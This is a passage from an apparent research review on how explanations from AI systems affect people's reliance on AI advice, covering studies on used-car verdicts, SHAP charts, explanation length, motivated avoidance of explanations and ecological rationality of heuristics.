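The first two rows of the table are the published results, and the other three follow from them.

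| | No explanation | Explanation | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| All verdicts accepted | 67.4% | 71.5% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
| Accepted verdicts that were right | 77.8% | 78.2% | 78.3% | 77.7% |
| Correct decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 65.0% |

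With explanations, people accepted about four more verdicts in every hundred and made three more correct decisions, but the share of accepted verdicts that were right hardly changed. People did better mostly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been correct 75% of the time, more often than either group. The gain in correct decisions is also uncertain. It was significant in the planned one-sided test, but a two-sided 95% interval extends to no effect.

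Accepting more of an AI's verdicts helps only if the AI is accurate enough. The separate verdicts made people accept 4.9 percentage points more of the right verdicts and reject 6.1 points fewer of the wrong ones. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, people made about two more correct decisions per hundred, although the gain wasn't statistically significant. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, the separate verdicts would lead to fewer correct decisions.

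### An explanation as a sign of competence

A user who sees that a system gives reasons may conclude that it is competent and then check its answer less closely, even if she hasn't read the reasons.

If people respond to the mere presence of reasons, an explanation with no content should also work. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. The term goes back to a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". This empty reason persuaded people when the request was small but not when it was large. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in 2019, and according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, their placebic explanations could increase trust without adding anything useful.

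Real explanations can have a similar effect. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. People may have responded to the mere presence of reasons, or they may have read the reasons carefully and found those for wrong answers just as convincing.

In a more recent study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a system for Bayesian optimization, a method of choosing which settings to try next. They trusted the system more, and rated it as more reliable and competent, when it came with an explanation, whether as rules, a picture or text. These ratings can't show that the trust was misplaced, since a good explanation may be a good reason to trust a system.

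The used-car experiment provides a better test, because the researchers controlled how informative one of the cues was. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its verdict from the photographs agreed with its verdict from the specifications, so agreement did not indicate whether the overall verdict was correct. Yet showing that the two agreed raised acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing that they disagreed made almost no difference.

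Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, because nobody told them which of their decisions were correct. Outside the experiment, a conclusion is usually more likely to be right when two appraisers reach it, but here both verdicts came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice. The figures for wrong verdicts are rough because only eight cars had verdicts that agreed and were wrong.

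Several experiments have failed to find that explanations raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared three classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations didn't increase reported trust in any of them, and lowered it for the most accurate one. Some of the explanations were random, which made them close to placebic, but no explanation made people trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong.

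More recent results are also mixed. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and found that full explanations lowered people's trust in a trustworthy system. The researchers suspect the explanations were too long or complex. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice. Their confidence and self-reported reliance on the AI were about the same with and without explanations.

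An explanation may matter more when people have little else to judge the system by. Someone who repeatedly watches a classifier fail can ignore its explanations, while the participants in the used-car experiment never found out when the AI was wrong. That would explain the difference between those two studies, but probably not all the other differences between studies.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace how explanations affect trust and how trust leads to errors. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's, and about half also saw SHAP explanations with a small number of features. Because the model was 98% accurate, the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice in the experiment was right only half the time. On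 average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in the twelve cases and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice reduced their scores by about 0.4 correct answers each.

Participants who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can cause overreliance by increasing trust and shifting responsibility to the AI.

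The evidence for this is weak. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People who had gone along with the AI may have rated it more highly for that reason. Explanations correlated at only 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones, and with 200 people neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Their model also implies that explanations have a negligible effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency, about 0.03. This is the product of its estimates for the effect of explanations on perceived transparency (0.192) and the total effect of transparency on harmful switches (0.173).

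### One bar instead of the whole sum

Suppose the loan officer's next applicant has the following SHAP chart. The baseline is 20%, and the bank's limit is still 25%.

| Feature | Contribution (percentage points) | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | −12 | ◀ ████████████ |
| Missed payments | +9 | █████████ ▶ |
| Existing debt | +7 | ███████ ▶ |
| New job | +6 | ██████ ▶ |

The prediction is 20 − 12 + 9 + 7 + 6 = 30%, so the bank's system recommends refusal. But the longest bar, for savings, points toward approval. The officer notices it first and assumes the whole chart points the same way. It also fits an easy explanation, that people with good savings repay their loans, so she doesn't add up the other bars. She may then override the recommendation, believing that the chart supports her decision.

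This shortcut is hard to give up because it often gives the right answer. Suppose the baseline is exactly at the limit, each bar is equally likely to point either way, and every length up to some maximum is equally likely. With two bars, the longer one always points the same way as the total. With three, the longest bar misleads only if the other two both point against it (a 1 in 4 chance) and are longer than it combined (a 1 in 2 chance), so the shortcut is right 7 times out of 8.

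| Number of bars | Longest bar agrees with the total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 83.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% |

Real charts won't follow these assumptions exactly, but an officer who reads only the longest bar could go through many files before the shortcut misled her. She might do worse by adding up the bars if she made mistakes, as CoXAM estimated people did on the wine task.

The length of a bar also depends on how the designer divides the information. If the bank's software combined missed payments, existing debt and the new job into one "financial history" feature, the chart would have bars of +22 and −12. The longest bar would now point toward refusal, although the model and its prediction would be the same. Splitting a feature has the opposite effect, as with education, which the practitioners' data recorded twice.

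Merging bars would also be a good test of the shortcut. Researchers could show half the participants the chart with four bars and the other half the chart with two, and ask both groups what the model predicts. If the first group answered "low risk" more often, the cause would have to be the way the chart divides the total. The existing evidence is less direct. The practitioners and think-aloud participants who went by the most visible feature might have misunderstood the scale or already believed that the feature mattered.

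### Long and fluent text

A reader who can't judge whether an explanation is correct can still see how long it is and how sure it sounds. If she takes a detailed explanation as a sign of careful work, she will become more confident in the answer without checking it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of explanation length by showing 179 people language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia questions. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers had prompted the models to write each explanation in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words. The longest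 had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if length made no difference as if it did.

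Both scores are low partly because the models were instructed to write "I am sure" or "I am not sure" regardless of the answer's quality, so readers who relied on these words were using a worthless clue. Another 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, and their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers had a much higher AUC, 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach readers.

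Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, by keeping only the responses where it did. People's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. But participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers did not become more accurate. Recognizing that an answer is doubtful doesn't improve a decision if the person has no better answer, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When they departed from the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

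Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, suggests that the effect of length comes from people mistaking a fluent explanation for their own understanding of the subject. This may be true, but Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the AI was to be right, not how well they understood the subject. Koch also cites a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge when to delegate a task to the AI. In his view, this happens when an explanation lets people see where the model's reasoning differs from theirs.

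Longer text can also help people find errors. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested explanations of answers to factual questions, with 75 online workers in each group. Compared with short explanations, long ones made people better at judging the answers when they read the explanations, but worse when they listened to them. Readers can go back over a sentence that listeners would have to remember. The content probably matters too. Some of these explanations were sentences taken from a source, which people can compare with the answer, whereas a model that writes 100 words to support its own answer may add no evidence.

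A model's explanation can leave people less confident than other kinds of help do. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people used several kinds of help to judge whether claims were true. They were too confident when they were wrong, but those who read only a model's explanation were less confident than those who read retrieved passages.

Experienced people can find a written rationale persuasive too. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts and the rest community volunteers, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go forward. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a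 third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), reports that AI help made evaluators about nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry.

Across 3,002 decisions, adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation made evaluators follow it more often but did not improve their decisions. Accounts of the study differ on whether evaluators who saw the rationale did better than those without AI. Lane and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both groups with AI did better. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which summarizes a later version, reports an improvement only for the group that saw recommendations without a rationale.

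The rationale may have replaced one kind of error with another. A post on Okoone's company blog, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, reports that evaluators who saw the rationale let fewer weak entries through but rejected more good ones. Lane and colleagues also warn that rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. According to Okoone, the researchers judged the decisions against four experts' opinions. Those experts may also undervalue unusual entries, which is hard to check because rejected projects rarely go ahead.

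Evaluators sometimes reject an AI's reason but still agree with its conclusion. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes the organization's use of AI to screen entries. In 53% of cases where the AI and a human reviewer both failed an entry, the reviewer thought at least one of the AI's reasons was wrong. These reviewers may have had reasons of their own for failing the entry. Because the figure covers only cases where they agreed with the AI, it doesn't show how often a bad reason led a reviewer to overrule it.

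### Detail that hides errors

Reading an explanation also takes attention away from the case itself. Suppose a clerk types an extra zero in a loan applicant's income, so the file shows a school caretaker earning $380,000. The loan officer could notice the error. But if she spends her time working out how the model weighs income, she may understand the calculation fully and never check whether the income figure is correct.

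Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar effect when people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. According to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seeing how the model arrived at its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause. The drawn routes in the maze experiments exposed the AI's errors, but a formula may not, because someone can confirm that its arithmetic is right without learning that the apartment is unusual.

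In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) observed the shift of attention directly by giving eye-tracking glasses to 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Each person used two versions of a tool that suggested six changes to a ward's schedule. One version added brief reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

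| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Looking time spent on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Looking time spent on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 7 (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

With the reasons on the screen, people spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the schedule. Some of this change is unavoidable, since extra text takes time to read. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule by eye, but the same eye movements could mean that people checked less than they should have. The results fit either interpretation because the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, but didn't measure whether the suggestions were good. Acceptance figures were nearly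 equal with and without reasons, which doesn't show that reasons have no effect. The number of accepted suggestions varied by about one and a half from person to person, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a difference of half a suggestion.

Extra detail didn't always reassure these staff. In another task, they read forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many colleagues would be absent. When Rollwagen and colleagues added shaded bands to show the uncertainty of the forecasts, the staff's average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Many misread the bands when asked on which days the forecasts were most or least certain. Their answers to the other questions didn't get significantly better or worse.

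Short explanations may leave people more attention for the case they are deciding. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 online workers predicted either whether people had high incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a simple rule that explained it. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right. The AI's prediction made people more accurate on the income task but not on the reoffending task, and adding the rule did not significantly improve accuracy on either. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and the rule did not significantly change this.

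On the reoffending task, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw the rule. This difference points toward overload, but with numbers this small, it could be due to chance.

The used-car experiment is similarly inconclusive. The people shown the most information, three verdicts with an explanation for each, rejected 35.4% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 43.8% for those shown one verdict and no explanation. But they also accepted more of the right verdicts, as they would if the display had simply persuaded them. The researchers did not record what people looked at, and the four groups did not differ significantly in how they handled wrong verdicts.

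To test whether detail makes errors harder to notice, researchers could plant a visible mistake in the case, such as an extra zero in the income field, and track whether people look at it. Someone who never looks at the field missed the mistake because her attention was elsewhere. If she looks at it and still accepts the prediction, overload is less likely to be the reason, and she may have trusted the system over what she saw.

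## How expertise, habits and motives change the use of shortcuts

Two people can look at the same display and stop reading at different points. They may differ in expertise, for example if one loan officer has built risk models and her colleague has never seen a SHAP chart. They may also differ in whether they prefer to make decisions alone or leave them to someone else. Their pay may encourage or discourage them from reading the explanation.

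### Experts and novices

Experience did not predict satisficing in the 2024 experiment with practitioners, but that study recorded little about how people worked. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, again including Harmanpreet Kaur, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists one at a time, in sessions of a little over an hour. Participants thought aloud as they explored the *Titanic* data in a notebook with a trained model, a SHAP tutorial and SHAP charts, and they could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

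| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (mean) | 80.9% | 74.2% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Confidence in answers (1–7) | 5.95 | 6.1 |
| *Share of session spent on:* | | |
| Data and model | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| SHAP tutorial | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| SHAP charts | 31.6% | 32.1% |

The novices moved quickly from the data to the charts and built their understanding around the charts. They asked what the colors and axes meant, and went back to the same plots before answering. Few checked a chart against anything else, and one justified an answer simply as "based on the plot". The experts started with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses about the data. They read one typical chart, skimmed the similar ones, and often ran their own code to test an idea. After a first look, many of them felt they understood enough and stopped consulting particular charts.

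Both ways of working fit Simon's stopping rule, but the novice takes the candidate answer from the chart, while the expert takes it from her own hypothesis. Either can be wrong. One novice misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and was satisfied when an individual prediction seemed to agree. Women were far more likely to survive, as another novice read correctly from the plot. Several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and took these faults as a further reason to ignore it. Only two of the 12 distinguished problems with SHAP from problems with the data or the model. An expert who dismisses a sound chart this way risks underreliance.

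Naqvi and colleagues attribute the novices' higher score to their thorough reading, but the gap could easily be chance. The difference was two-thirds of a question on a ten-question test. Because the groups were small and scores varied widely, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points in the experts' favor to 21 in the novices'. The timings don't lend much support to the explanation either, since both groups spent about a third of the session on the charts. Novices spent longer on the tutorial, but people who already knew such tools needed it less.

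The study can't show how much the SHAP charts influenced either group, because everyone had them. Finding out whether the charts helped or hurt would require testing experts and novices without them. The questions also tested how well people interpreted explanations, so reading the charts closely should have led to better answers. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have needed to include some charts that pointed to wrong answers.

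"Expert" is a loose label here too. All the participants were between 21 and 30 years old, and a score of 67% on a test of AI literacy separated the experts from the rest. The researchers chose this cut-off partly to get groups of similar size, and moved a few people to the other group after interviewing them. A first round of recruitment had brought in 400 people with high scores, but interviews suggested that most of them knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study.

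Twenty-three think-aloud sessions are still useful for finding out which strategies people use. The researchers labeled themes in the transcripts before reintroducing the expert and novice categories, which made them less likely to find only what they expected. Experts preferred dense displays such as partial dependence plots and distrusted simple bar charts, whereas novices liked the bar charts and found the dense plots cluttered. This contrast deserves a larger test because, if it holds more widely, simple charts are most persuasive to novices, who are least prepared to question them.

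### Habits of deciding

People also bring habits to decisions of any kind. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, tested whether three such habits predict how people use an AI's advice. They measured the habits with the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, in which people rate statements about themselves as true (2 points), sometimes true (1) or not true (0).

| Pattern | What a high scorer does | Highest possible score | Average score |
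|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Searches thoroughly and weighs alternatives before deciding | 12 | 9.4 |
| Hypervigilance | Decides in a hurried, anxious way | 10 | 4.3 |
| Buckpassing | Avoids decisions or leaves them to others | 12 | 4.6 |

The 810 participants were unpaid volunteers who wanted to learn about their own decision-making style. Each judged ten statements about food as fact or myth, for an imagined pamphlet on children's health. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could answer at once or ask to see ChatGPT's verdict, and after that its explanation. The researchers had generated the text in July 2023 and warned participants that it might be wrong. Six of the ten verdicts available to each person were right.

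On average, people asked for the verdict on 30% of the statements and for the explanation on 23%. The questionnaire scores predicted some of the differences between them:

| | Buckpassing | Vigilance | Hypervigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the verdict | More often | No clear link | No clear link |
| Asking for the explanation | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Time on an explanation, per extra point | 0.40 seconds less | 0.53 seconds more | No clear link |
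| Self-reported reliance on the AI | Higher | No clear link | No clear link |

These effects are small. High scorers on buckpassing (at least one standard deviation above average) asked for 33% of the verdicts, and low scorers asked for 25%. The link weakened when the researchers allowed for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). In that analysis, going from the bottom of the buckpassing scale to the top multiplies the odds of asking by about 1.8. Rating one's knowledge of nutrition as average instead of above average has about the same effect. So how much people thought they knew about food mattered at least as much as how they usually make decisions, and it is sensible to ask for more help with an unfamiliar subject.

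The differences in reading time are also small. People spent an average of 14 seconds between opening an explanation and answering, and someone one standard deviation above the average for buckpassing would differ from someone one standard deviation below it by about 2.4 seconds.

These results don't show that buckpassers follow more bad advice. High scorers judged 68% of the statements correctly and low scorers 71%, not a significant difference. The "reliance" in the last row of the table is self-reported, and people who look at more verdicts may report relying on them more. The researchers also removed the 18 people who finished in under four minutes, which was a reasonable way to exclude careless answers but may also have excluded some of the heaviest users of shortcuts. They mention an earlier study by Jugovac and colleagues that compared maximizers with satisficers directly and found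 no difference in how they handled AI recommendations.

Whether asking for the verdict was a good idea depended on how often ChatGPT was right.

| | Correct answers after seeing the verdict | Correct answers without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| When the verdict was right | 90% | 84% |
| When the verdict was wrong | 23% | 57% |

These figures imply that when six in ten of ChatGPT's verdicts were right, people judged about 63% of statements correctly after looking at the verdict and 73% without looking. But ChatGPT had originally been right about 27 of the 30 statements in the pool, and the researchers reversed six of its verdicts to get enough errors. At its original accuracy of 90%, the same figures would give 83% with the verdict and 81% without. The two would be equal if ChatGPT were right 85% of the time. This comparison is rough, because people probably asked for help with the statements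 they found hardest. Still, a habit of leaving decisions to ChatGPT could have made people less accurate in the experiment but slightly more accurate outside it.

### Expectations that carry over

People also form expectations about a particular system, often from using it for a different task. A chatbot that has corrected the loan officer's emails for months may seem more believable when it explains why an applicant is likely to default.

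In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju gave 240 people the same simulated AI for three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The researchers wrote the AI's outputs in advance to control its accuracy on each task. Each participant chose 30 times whether to accept the AI's output or act on their own, and estimated how accurate the AI was.

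Their opinions of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. People who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was 90% accurate would begin the travel task with a rating 6 to 8 points above that of someone who finished at 70%.

Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each task, because an AI can be good at one and bad at another. That seems too strict, since the same developer built the system for all three tasks and good grammar is at least weak evidence of competence elsewhere. Whether people carry over their beliefs too much depends on how closely accuracy on one task correlates with accuracy on the next. The ratings would also be somewhat correlated if nobody carried anything over, because trusting people tend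 to rate a system highly on every task.

Within each task, people revised their opinions in the right direction but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. In a common version of the rule, the user treats her first opinion as a number of imagined past cases and adds what she sees:

expected accuracy = (imagined right answers + observed right answers) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

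Suppose the officer expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had seen it get eight of ten cases right. She then checks ten outputs and finds that only five are right. Her new estimate should be (8 + 5)/20 = 65%. If she lowered her estimate by only half as much as she should, she would still put it at 72.5%.

How quickly a user should revise her opinion of an AI depends on how much evidence supported that opinion. If she had seen 30 cases, 24 of them right, and then saw 10 more, 5 of them right, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate of the AI's accuracy only from 80% to (24 + 5)/40 = 72.5%. Slow revision is therefore reasonable for someone with long experience of the AI on this task, but a mistake for someone whose high opinion came from a few emails the AI corrected well.

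Believing that the AI was accurate led people to accept more of its outputs. The role of self-confidence is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, confident people relied on the AI less than unconfident people with the same beliefs about it, but according to its introduction, confidence made no difference once the researchers accounted for those beliefs.

### The AI complacency model

A high opinion of a system could also change how a person thinks while using it. Nosrati and Motaghi (2025), in *The AI Complacency Model*, propose this sequence:

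1. The user comes to see the AI as reliable.
2. She moves from systematic processing, in which she examines the content of an answer, to heuristic processing, in which she goes by simple cues.
3. She watches less closely for errors.
4. Her work gets worse.

They use bounded rationality to identify three conditions that affect the second step: how much the user knows, how much information she can handle, and how much time she has. An officer who knows little about credit and has twelve files to finish by noon should be especially likely to make the switch.

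This theory is untested, and its creators present no data for it. Le and Kunz have studied AI complacency among service employees, but they used their own framework. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran a field experiment on recruiters to examine what happens as AI assistance improves. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School concludes from it that the joint performance of people and AI may not improve at the same rate as the AI. Complacency could produce that result, but so could other factors.

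Biswas and colleagues found that people who thought the AI was accurate accepted more of its outputs, which fits the model's starting point. The findings don't show that anyone changed how they processed information, because a person who weighs the effort of checking against its benefit will also check less when the AI is more accurate or time is short.

One way to tell a deliberate shortcut from complacency would be to ask people afterwards what they left unchecked. Someone who chose to skip a check should know that she skipped it and be less sure of that part of the answer. A complacent user would be more likely to believe she had checked the whole answer.

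### Avoiding an explanation on purpose

The officer may also have reasons not to want an explanation. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a position paper without new data, applies a theory by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In this theory, people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. If an explanation seems to offer nothing on any of these counts, the user is indifferent, and a little effort is enough to put her off. If she expects it to make her feel bad, she may avoid it even when reading it takes no effort.

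In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan tested this second kind of avoidance with real loans. Online participants acted as loan officers and decided how a private American lender would allocate $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI rated as low risk and one whom it rated as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, separately, an explanation of it. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to a third-party summary by Altiorem.

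HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction. When Chan presented the explanation as a way to find out whether the AI used race and gender, these participants were also 9 or 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip it.

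People who avoided the explanations had something to gain from not knowing. When an explanation showed that the AI had counted race or gender against a borrower, more people overrode the recommendation that would earn them the most. A person who skips the explanation can earn the bonus and still think of herself as fair. Chan calls this willful ignorance. Other participants seem to have disapproved of it. Altiorem reports that when they could cut a decision-maker's earnings, they imposed penalties 51% higher on those who had chosen not to see the explanation.

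In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) preregistered the experiment's most useful comparison for separating motive from effort. For some participants, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with a meaningless detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

| What distinguishes the borrowers | Effort of reading the explanation | Moral reason to avoid it | Extra avoidance when pay depends on repayment |
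|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | About the same | Yes | 9 to 10 percentage points |
| Odd or even phone number | About the same | No | Almost none |

People paid for repayment did not skip the phone-number explanations more often, which suggests that they were not simply trying to save effort. Their extra avoidance also faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial.

Most of the skipping probably had other causes, though. Altiorem puts the increase at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, which implies that avoidance rose from about 45% to 54%. So about five in six of the people who skipped the explanation when their pay depended on repayment would probably have skipped it on fixed pay too. They may have been saving effort or thought the prediction was all they needed. Chan could test this by showing the explanation automatically and adding a button to hide it. Someone who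 doesn't want to know would have a reason to press it, unlike someone who only wants to save effort.

These results are consistent with the maze experiments, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced overreliance. In those experiments, people earned the bonus by answering correctly, and checking helped them do so. In Chan's experiment, the prediction helped people earn the bonus, but reading the explanation could make them want to give it up.

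### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

People can also skip an explanation because they don't see how it would help. Chan ran a second experiment, which didn't involve fairness, in which participants tried to predict whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had rated the loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

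This news should have made the explanation more valuable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the gap is the reason for the rating in half of such cases.

| | Chance of repayment if the gap is the reason | Chance of repayment if something else is | Correct predictions without the explanation | Correct predictions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the certificate | 35% | 30% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
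| After learning about it | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |

Before the news, a participant should predict default whatever the explanation shows, so the explanation can't improve her accuracy. Afterwards, she should predict repayment if the gap is the reason and default if it isn't. She can't tell which is true without the explanation, so it can now raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Chan's participants, by contrast, offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan showed them how the two pieces of information fit together. Effort can't easily account for the fall, since the explanation was no harder to read than before. Perhaps, once the certificate showed them that the gap was harmless, they felt they had their answer and didn't ask whether the AI's rating had anything to do with the gap.

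## When taking the shortcut is the right choice

Calling Chan's participants mistaken for undervaluing the explanation requires a standard of good judgment. The two research traditions that followed Simon use different standards, so they may disagree about whether a loan officer who reads only half her screen is doing anything wrong.

### Two standards

Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition compare people's answers with a normative model, such as Bayes' rule, and call the difference a bias. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, people who ignored the mix of professions were wrong by this standard, even if the same habit serves them well elsewhere. One advantage is that researchers can identify a faulty answer before they know the outcome.

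Gerd Gigerenzer, Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and others judge a heuristic by its results in the environment where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that ignoring information can make a judgment more accurate, even when the information is free and there is plenty of time. They reject the common view that people who use simple rules always give up some accuracy to save effort.

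Supporters of this view also doubt that a normative model is always available. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) use simple heuristics to build an AI assistant. They point out that methods for finding the best choice assume a known set of states and outcomes. Without such a set, the best choice is not well defined. The loan officer is partly in this position, because she can count how many past applicants defaulted but can't list everything that might happen to the current applicant.

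### How ignoring information can improve accuracy

Take-the-best is a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. A person who uses it goes through the cues (the available pieces of evidence) in order of validity, stops at the first one that favors one school over the other, and picks that school. A cue's validity is the share of its guesses that are right:

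validity = correct inferences using the cue ÷ possible inferences using the cue

Suppose there are 100 pairs of schools in which only one has low writing scores, and that school has the higher dropout rate in 80 of them. The validity of low writing scores is then 0.8.

Gigerenzer and two colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight. They used 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, and tested each method on cases it had not been fitted to. Regression fit the original data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, even though it used an average of 2.4 cues compared with 7.7 for regression. This surprised the researchers, who had expected take-the-best to be slightly less accurate. Experienced decision theorists they asked usually guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points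 worse.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the true pattern and what a method would find on average over many samples. Variance is how much its findings change from one sample to another, and noise is the part nobody can predict. In one example, the true temperature over a year follows a cubic curve, and several methods estimate it from 30 noisy readings. A quadratic curve is too simple to match the true one, so it is biased. A tenth-degree curve is flexible enough to match it, but it also fits the noise in the 30 readings, and on average it predicts worse than the quadratic.

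Take-the-best keeps variance low because it estimates fewer quantities. Eight cues form 28 pairs that might overlap, and take-the-best ignores all of these overlaps, each of which a small sample would estimate poorly. In a task about city populations, changing the rule to account for overlap reduced its accuracy to about that of more complicated methods.

The advantage depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed one artificial environment in which take-the-best beat the version that allows for overlap, and another in which it lost. In the city task, take-the-best was also compared only with methods from the 1990s or earlier, including a small neural network. Another interpretation comes from a 2018 paper by Parpart and colleagues, mentioned by Fu and Sridharan, which treats heuristics as Bayesian inference with extremely strong prior assumptions. On this view, a heuristic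 succeeds because its assumptions suit the environment, and a Bayesian who started with the right assumptions would do at least as well. Fu and Sridharan object that this work covers only basic heuristics and assumes that the states and outcomes are known.

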